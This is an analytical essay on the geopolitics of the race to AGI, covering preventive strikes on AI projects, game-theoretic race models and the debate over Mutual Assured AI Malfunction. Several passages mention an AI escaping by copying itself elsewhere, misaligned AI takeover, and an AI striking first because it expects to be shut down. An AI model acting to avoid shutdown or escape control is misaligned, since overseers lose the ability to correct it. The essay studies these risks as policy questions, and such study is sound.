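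Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sees speed as the danger. In 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an "overwhelming" need to strike first, even with incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though most of what he describes is preventive. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and do serious harm before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

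A simple calculation illustrates their disagreement. Suppose the period of uncertainty would last 20 years at the present pace, with a 2 percent chance each year that somebody miscalculates and attacks. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. If racing shortened the period to five years and the annual risk stayed the same, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, as Kreps hopes. But if racing also raised the annual risk to 10 percent, the chance would be about 41 percent. Racing and keeping the present pace would be equally dangerous if racing raised the annual risk to about 7.8 percent, nearly four times its original level.

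Nobody knows whether the true multiple is above or below four, but there are reasons to side with Brundage. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. A shorter period of uncertainty leaves less to gain by hurrying through it. They add that racing encourages secrecy, while Kreps's argument depends on rivals being fairly open. The arithmetic also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, but a state might still attack afterwards to protect its lead.

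Kreps's historical example also supports openness better than speed. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. American satellite photographs, taken from 1960 onward, showed that the Soviets were not. The fear eased because the Americans could see more, and building missiles faster would not have had the same effect. Kreps is probably right that ambiguity is dangerous, but governments can try to reduce it without speeding up AI.

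### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice about rivals' nuclear programmes many times. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet programme while it was still small. In 1950, the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. The Eisenhower administration also considered preventive war but formally rejected it in 1954.

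The Kennedy administration was strongly interested in stopping China from building a nuclear bomb. In July 1963, it told its negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year, State Department planners concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify an attack. President Johnson and his advisers decided against attacking in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

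American officials judged that a rival's bomb would harm the United States too little, or a strike would harm it too much, to justify attacking. Later events supported that judgment in China's case, since President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first test. This offers only some reassurance to people who expect a rival's AGI to be intolerable, because a country can have a few bombs without dominating anyone, and it is still disputed whether AGI would be as limited.

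Weaker countries have fared worse. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 with a single air raid. Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor was more successful, since Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor.

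Stuxnet, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The attacks did heavy damage, but inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) reports that the two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026, this time aiming at its military and senior leaders.

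Osirak suggests revising the calculation's assumption that a failed strike leaves the rival's chance of dominance unchanged. Suppose instead that a failed strike makes the rival try harder and multiplies that chance by 1.5, up to a maximum of 100 percent. With a loss of 100, a cost of 20 and a 50 percent chance of success, the threshold for striking rises from 40 percent to 70 percent. At 70 percent, the expected loss without a strike is 70. A strike reduces it to 50, because the strike has a 50 percent chance of failing, which would make the rival certain to dominate. The reduction of 20 equals the cost of the strike.

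*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is a statistical study of attacks on nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. It includes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. States were more likely to attack a country's facilities, or consider it, when they had fought that country before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and an American president would see China as meeting the other two conditions.

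But the dataset covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, and many of these came during wars that had already begun, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. It is therefore a poor guide to how often the United States or China would attack the other's AI projects. In the closest precedents, the United States in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear program, but neither did. Two cases are very few, but they fit the view that a powerful target's ability to retaliate does much to deter an attack.

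AI projects also differ from nuclear ones as targets. A reactor is large, fixed and hard to replace, whereas a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours. But the biggest training runs need enormous data centres, which are easy to find and difficult to protect. Vogt and Kollars expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. It did so as part of a war, not to stop anyone from reaching AGI, but a preventive strike on a data centre would no longer be the first attack on one.

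### Striking to stop an AI

A government might also fear that its rival would lose control of AGI. Let *m* be the probability of this, and suppose that it would cause a loss as great as the rival's dominance. A strike is then worthwhile if (*d* + *m*) × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *d* is 30 percent and *m* is 20 percent, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success has an expected benefit of 25, which exceeds a *C* of 20. Neither risk alone would justify the strike, since the expected benefit would be 15 for dominance and 10 for loss of control.

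The second fear leaves more room for persuasion, because even a rival that wants dominance does not want its own AI to escape. A government with good evidence that a project was unsafe could share that evidence before attacking, and the rival would have a strong reason to listen unless it suspected a trick to slow it down. Timing would also matter, since bombing a data centre might stop an AI that was still confined there but would achieve much less once the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

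Rendall and colleagues suggest that something like Schelling's reciprocal fear could arise between people and an AI. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to try to shut it down, so both would have a reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate. The superpowers eased this problem by making their forces hard to destroy, which left each side less afraid of a surprise attack. People could give an AI less reason to act first by making it harder to shut down, but that would also make it harder to stop if its goals turned out to be dangerous.

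## Is the race to AGI a prisoner's dilemma?

A government that decides not to attack a rival's AGI project still has to decide how fast to run its own. Many writers treat this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if both held back. If they are right, appeals for restraint will achieve little unless the incentives change. But the race may be a coordination game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

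Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it. In a typical version, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison, and if both talk, each serves five. If only one talks, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Talking shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so two rational suspects both talk and serve five years each, when they could have served one by staying silent.

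In a coordination game, the best choice depends on what the other player does. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. If one goes after the stag, the other should help, but if one hunts rabbits, the other should too. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing plans alone. Both prefer the stag, so each will hunt it if confident that the other will too.

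A philosophy teacher's 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, but using them as a different game. If building an arsenal costs 1, and a country can take 2 from its rival when it alone has one, then building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore build, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. But once each can retaliate, neither gains by firing at a rival that is holding its fire. The Cold War can therefore support pessimism or optimism about AGI, depending on whether racing to build it is more like building nuclear weapons or using them.

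### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the race to one decision. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country, the first mover, will build AGI and receive a payoff of *A*. The second mover can still adopt the technology and receives *B*.

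If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Whenever either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from shared dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new biological weapons or a war between great powers.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Two cautious countries can each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60. A country that races alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − *c*, or 76 − *c*, while its cautious rival can expect 44 − *c*. If both race, each can expect 60 − *c*. With a *c* of 10, a country's payoffs are:

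| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 60 | 34 |
| Race | 66 | 50 |

Racing pays more in both columns, so both countries race and get 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* rises to 30, the payoffs become:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 60 | 14 |
| Race | 46 | 30 |

A country with a cautious rival would now lose 14 by racing, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too, so the race has become a coordination game.

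The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is what a country gains by racing alone, before counting the danger. In this example, racing adds 0.2 to its chance of a prize worth 80 more than second place, so the gain is 16.

When *c* is above 16, a government no longer gains by exploiting a cautious rival, but it still has reason to fear being exploited. If *q* is the probability that the rival will be cautious, caution has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above 16/*c*. At a *c* of 30, a government would have to be at least 53 percent confident that its rival will be cautious. At a *c* of 80, 20 percent would be enough. A greater shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible with less trust. Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

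The forum post reaches a similar result by considering the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. Building it alone is then worthwhile only if the expected gain from victory exceeds the expected loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. Many people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma also put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and should probably check whether the two beliefs are consistent.

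### When AGI gets close

Governments can change their pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI. If nobody does, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. Otherwise the game ends.

Repetition lets a country punish cheating. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries stay cautious until one races, and after that both race for good. Suppose that the interim return per round is 3 for each country if both are cautious, 1 for each if both race, and 5 for a country that races alone. These figures are invented, and *c* is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The expected totals are:

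| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Staying cautious | Cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 87 | 64.2 |
| 50 percent | 63 | 61 |
| 80 percent | 60.8 | 63.9 |

While AGI is remote, a player who cheats gives up many rounds of benefits from cooperation for a small chance of reaching AGI first in the current round. When AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, the cheater has little future cooperation to lose, and the race may be over before the rival can retaliate.

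The model keeps *p* constant, although Abraham and colleagues note that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. If it does, cooperation could become fragile well before the end, because a government that expected its rival to cheat in the last few rounds would have less to gain from being cautious in earlier ones.

But AGI being close makes cooperation harder in this example only because *c* is below 16. Suppose that *c* is 30 and that each country must choose one pace and keep to it. With the same interim returns, a country that races alone gains 2 in each round without AGI but loses 14 if AGI arrives. Mutual caution is stable only if the chance of AGI in each round is above 12.5 percent. If the chance is below that, the interim gains from racing outweigh the risk of a disaster that probably won't come soon. Governments that took the danger seriously enough might therefore find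 restraint easier as AGI approached.

### Teams, sabotage and wonder weapons

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this kind of race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each of several teams has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

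Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3 (0.9 minus 0.6). A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.3, for a score of 0.4. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, the weaker team's win lowers that chance from 60 to 30 percent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in this model, teams that know too much about a rival's progress may spend less on safety. A team that sees a competitor just behind it has a clear reason to cut corners. But each team chooses only once, so it can't respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too.

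Another RAND author, Root (2026), models a series of games between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the first game, the two countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the games include dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others.

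The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repetition. It makes matters worse in Root's games, but in the model by Abraham and colleagues it can support cooperation when both countries earn more by being cautious together than by racing together. That condition is doubtful if racing brings in customers and investment long before AGI arrives. In both papers, though, a big enough shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

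### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

David Tan, a finance scholar, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it does not. In his model, two countries are close to AGI and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each country loses *D*. If the country that comes second gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

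Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Coming second: −(1 − π)*D*

A country is indifferent between deploying and not deploying when the two payoffs are equal. The disaster term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving a threshold of *V* = *I*/π. A country deploys if the prize is worth more than that, however bad the disaster would be.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A country that waits is not attacked and gets zero. The disaster term then appears only in the payoff for striking, and the threshold becomes:

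*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

If *I* is 10 and π is 0.5, the threshold in the nuclear case is 120 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and 1,020 when the loss is 1,000. In the AGI case, the threshold is 20 for either loss.

In the AGI race, countries start to deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. But with a *D* of 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 60, deploying first has an expected payoff of −30 and coming second has one of −50, so a rational country deploys even though it expects a loss. A worse disaster widens the region. Tan therefore expects that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the incentives. They could make whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit a large deposit, or guarantee the loser a share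 of the prize. With a *D* of 100, the loser's share would have to be about 45 percent for both countries to wait as long as would be best for them jointly.

Tan's algebra is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, which would give both zero instead of −30 or −50. He is modelling a race that has already started, in which each country assumes that the other will deploy. Waiting is useless in his AGI case because he assumes that the rival's deployment would carry the same chance of disaster.

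Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r* if the first country waits, and otherwise never does. The threshold becomes:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*)/π

In Tan's AGI case *r* is 1, and in his nuclear case it is 0. If *r* is 0.8, the threshold is 40 when the disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 220 when it would mean a loss of 1,000. So a one-in-five chance that the rival would hold back is enough to make the size of the disaster matter a great deal.

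Waiting could also help if it only delayed the rival's deployment, since Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research. If the delay raised the chance that the rival's AGI would be safe from 50 to 60 percent, the thresholds would again be 40 and 220.

Tan also describes how fear of disaster could speed up the race. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI would have a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With a *D* of 100, its threshold falls from 20 to zero, because deploying first now seems to protect the world from a more reckless competitor. Two governments can each believe this about the other. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival would hold back, this belief still lowers the threshold, from 40 to 24. A government that thinks its rival is reckless may expect less restraint than that.

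*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives the best answer to Tan's assumption. It models two companies that push a dangerous technology forward until they decide to stop. If each can immediately see the other stop, a company can risk stopping first once the danger is high enough, because it knows that its rival will then want to stop too. A greater danger lowers the limit on how far they will go. In one numerical example from the paper, doubling the initial danger halves that limit.

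They also show how the pessimistic result can return. Both companies may race until disaster is certain if news that one has stopped travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm because it encourages each company to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets the companies slow down and speed up again. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research. In the main equilibria they study, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their most capable systems, because a company that cheats can then build up a longer lead before anyone responds.

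Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking companies, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Governments may be better than companies at hiding their projects and less willing to believe that a rival has really stopped. Tan's result therefore plausibly describes two governments that can't see what the other is doing, but it doesn't hold for every race that risks a shared disaster.

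### Objections to the RAND model

Abraham and colleagues list many of their model's limitations, including its assumption that both countries have the same information and interpret it in the same way. Suppose that American leaders think *c* is 30 and Chinese leaders think it is 10. China will race whatever the United States does, and if the Americans know this, they will race too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent cooperation, and even two worried governments may race if neither knows that the other is worried.

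The countries in the model are also equally capable. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a country with a large lead may choose to pause while the one behind it races to overtake it. They also find that pausing is less attractive when countries are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but in their model both countries race under some conditions.

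Treating each country as a single player leaves out the companies that do most of the development. In the RAND model, governments guide the pace of development, but in practice either the president or the companies might want to slow down when the other does not. Fudenberg and Koh report that several heads of American AI companies supported a slowdown in September 2026. There may also be more than two competitors. If each of five rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of being cautious, the chance that all five are cautious is only 59 percent.

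The dilemma also depends on speed being dangerous. If *c* were zero, two racing countries would get 60 each, the same as two cautious ones. Some people argue that slowing down would do little for safety because researchers need the most capable systems to learn how to control them. Racing might also be a poor way to win. Abraham and colleagues mention that a rushed project could cause small accidents, and the public reaction might then stall it.

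The most important simplification is that *c* is a fixed loss, which both countries suffer in full whenever either one races, even if the cautious country builds AGI first. That is reasonable for some dangers, such as a war that the race provokes. But it is a strange way to treat misalignment, because a reckless project that loses the race may never produce a dangerous AGI.

Suppose the countries lose *c* only when a country that raced gets to AGI first. Against a racing rival, a cautious country can expect 44 − 0.7*c*, while a racing one can expect 60 − *c*. Once *c* is above about 53, caution is better even if the rival is certain to race, because the careful project still has a 30 percent chance of finishing first. Each country should then be cautious whatever the other does, so the game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination game. The RAND finding that a country will always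 race if its rival does therefore depends on how the model assigns the loss from disaster. Treating that loss as fixed also leaves out safety research that could reduce the danger, and the possibility of an AI that makes its own choices.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in a country's interest. They start with payoffs that make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then argue that two of these payoffs are too high.

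They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think supporters of racing underestimate its dangers. They list five: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks ending in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the first. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent.

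Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a system to be dangerous does little good if its developers can't stop without falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Laws and institutions also take time to adapt, and better AI can speed that up only to a limited extent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A country with very advanced AI might overpower one with only today's systems, but not one a single step behind. The country behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. An AI that rapidly improved itself might produce a bigger lead, but it would be harder to control, so the winning government might not end up with the power.

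With these changes, a country whose rival is cautious gets 3 whether it races or not. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back and sometimes better, so their numbers alone don't justify holding back. They also warn readers to consider only the order of the payoffs.

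Their case is stronger when they consider how one country's choice affects the other's. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, and may create the competition it feared. In July 2025, they argued that the United States and China were not yet in a full race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. They also expect cooperation to bring added benefits, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint even slightly above 3, a country with a cautious rival would do better not to race.

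Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. Their payoffs favor racing in that case, but only because they rate mutual racing above falling under a rival's control. They acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If mutual racing made extinction likely enough, it would be worse than a rival's dominance, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

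## Can the threat of sabotage stop a bid for superintelligence?

A government that expects to gain by racing might still hold back if it thought a rival would wreck its project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that it already exists and that governments should strengthen it. Their critics mostly accept that states may be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects, but doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

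### The case for MAIM

Suppose the United States were close to building a superintelligence. If it kept control of the AI, it could develop weapons that no other country could match, an advantage Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare to the one the conquistadors had over the Aztecs. If it lost control, the AI would endanger China as much as America. China's survival would be at risk either way, so its leaders would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded. An American promise to use the AI peacefully would do little to reassure them, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

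Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a sudden leap from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. If this made research ten times faster, the leading country would make five years' progress in six months, so even a lead of a few months could frighten its rivals.

The argument also requires AI projects to be easy to damage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Most AI laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. For these reasons, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the superpowers' situation, even without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats threats of sabotage as a possible default. It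 adds that the threats could work without any attack if governments restrained their own projects to avoid provoking one.

### The escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn described a conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs. The lowest was an "ostensible crisis" and the highest was "spasm or insensate war", in which each side fires everything it has. Kahn wanted leaders to see how many places they could stop in between. He marked several thresholds that both sides would notice crossing, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon or the first attack on a superpower's homeland.

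MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and goes up through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government that escalates slowly gives its rival several chances to back down, and may succeed without using the more extreme measures.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss these rungs in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They also recommend preparing the means of sabotage before a crisis and building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

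Kahn's thresholds were obvious, whereas the lower rungs of this ladder are secret. If covert sabotage works, the victim may think its own engineers made a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. That is reasonable if only the damage matters. But they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which won't work if the rival doesn't notice the attack or blames somebody else.

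### How MAIM differs from MAD

MAIM's name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI project, and perhaps more |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival becomes dominant |
| What it has to observe | Missiles or explosions | The progress and purpose of research |
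| What has to survive | Weapons for retaliation | The ability to sabotage the rival |
| What both sides leave exposed | Cities | Data centres |

MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on a forecast of what its rival's research will lead to, whereas under MAD it can keep the peace by doing nothing unless someone attacks it. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this is the opposite of MAD, since nuclear peace came from neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, although an attack on an unfinished project would usually count as preventive.

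The two regimes also treat protection differently. The superpowers protected their missiles but left their cities exposed, and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Data centres take the place of cities under MAIM, but they are also what the two sides are competing to build, and their owners need to protect them from thieves and terrorists as well as the rival government.

The ability to sabotage an AI project may be less durable than a secure second-strike capability. According to Mazarr, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the attack. MAIM would then fail in the case that matters most, a bid that moved too fast or too secretly for anyone to stop.

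Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear warning of an attack and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. They find that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD survived even though the real world often fell short of its assumptions, and MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. They are right that MAIM needs secure retaliation less than MAD did, but it needs clear warning more, because governments would have to act before anyone has attacked them.

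### Would the threat be credible?

RAND published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In it, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that a non-nuclear attack could hit enough targets. They also argued that even a believable threat might not deter anyone, because a state would lose its AI programme by giving in, but would lose it by ignoring the threat only if the sabotage worked.

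Let *G* be the value of winning the race, *K* the extra cost of trying, and *s* the probability that sabotage stops the attempt. If a state that gives in gets nothing, the threat deters it only when:

(1 − *s*)*G* < *K*

With a *G* of 100 and a *K* of 10, sabotage would need more than a 90 percent chance of success.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage could be so reliable. He notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop games about AI that Abecassis has joined, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but he has never seen this stop development altogether. The games are weak evidence because their designers had to guess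 how well sabotage would work, but the other two points are stronger.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop development. States would aim their threats at especially dangerous activities, above all a recursion, and a rival that avoided those could continue its other AI work. This improves their case considerably, because a threat works better when the rival has something to lose. Suppose the permitted work is worth 30, and a state that attempts a recursion loses it if the sabotage succeeds. The threat then deters when (1 − *s*)*G* − *K* is less than 30, so sabotage needs a 60 percent chance of success instead of 90.

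But *G* may be much larger. If leaders think that winning is worth 1,000, the required chance of successful sabotage rises to 96 percent, even with the permitted work. MAIM assumes that states will run great risks to stop a rival because they expect superintelligence to bring total dominance, but a leader who expects this has an equally strong reason to pursue it and risk being sabotaged.

If sabotage isn't reliable enough, it would have to be backed by further punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. MIRI's essay warns that such punishment would be much more likely to escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

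Fear of retaliation could also deter the state making the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide that attacking an American AI project was more dangerous than letting it continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, but this doesn't answer the objection, which is about retaliation by the victim of the sabotage.

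### Where would the line be?

Rehman and colleagues also object that there is no obvious threshold for when a government should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself as the threshold. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

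MIRI's essay objects that a recursion might move too quickly for that, and that waiting for one means reacting at the last possible moment. It would also be hard to tell when one had begun. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. A laboratory could hand over 70 percent of its research to AI, then 90 percent, then 99, without any single step looking worth a war. Strategists call this gradual advance salami slicing.

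Developers themselves can't always tell in advance when a model will cross the line. According to MIRI, they have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. Training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, and its abilities may improve further after training, when engineers give it new tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could start with vague red lines and clarify them by talking to each other.

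They are right about deterrence in general, but the example doesn't help MAIM very much. Everybody would know if the power grid went down, but a recursion could take place in a building without visibly changing it. The example also supports Wildeford and Delaney's objection. If vague American threats are enough to keep foreign hackers away from the power grid, the same threats may also keep them away from American data centres.

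MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Governments could monitor these far more easily, but an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, which they think inspections could help to enforce. But they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't convincingly threaten to sabotage activities it can't yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid this problem by starting with espionage and moving to inspections later, which works only if the espionage is good enough.

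### What could spies find out?

The threat of sabotage can stop a bid for superintelligence only if rivals can detect the bid in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they probably couldn't. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't photograph a new algorithm, which may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

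Many laboratories also work at several sites, which gives an intelligence service a lot to watch, and a breakthrough might happen too quickly for its reports to reach anyone who could act in time. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it. The spying that MAIM requires also looks much like the spying a country would do to steal a rival's technology, so it could start a confrontation.

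Arnold worries that the United States might miss a new Chinese method and do nothing, or might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack. The second kind of mistake could be common. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that China is making a real bid for superintelligence, and that American intelligence would detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. An average century would then have 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms would be correct.

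Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on the response. Wohlstetter's team could accept them at bomber bases because they would lead only to an evacuation. Stepping up surveillance or demanding an explanation from Beijing would also do little harm. Destroying a data centre would do much more, which is a good argument for an escalation ladder with many mild steps. But if a recursion could reach superintelligence in weeks, a government might feel that it had no time for them.

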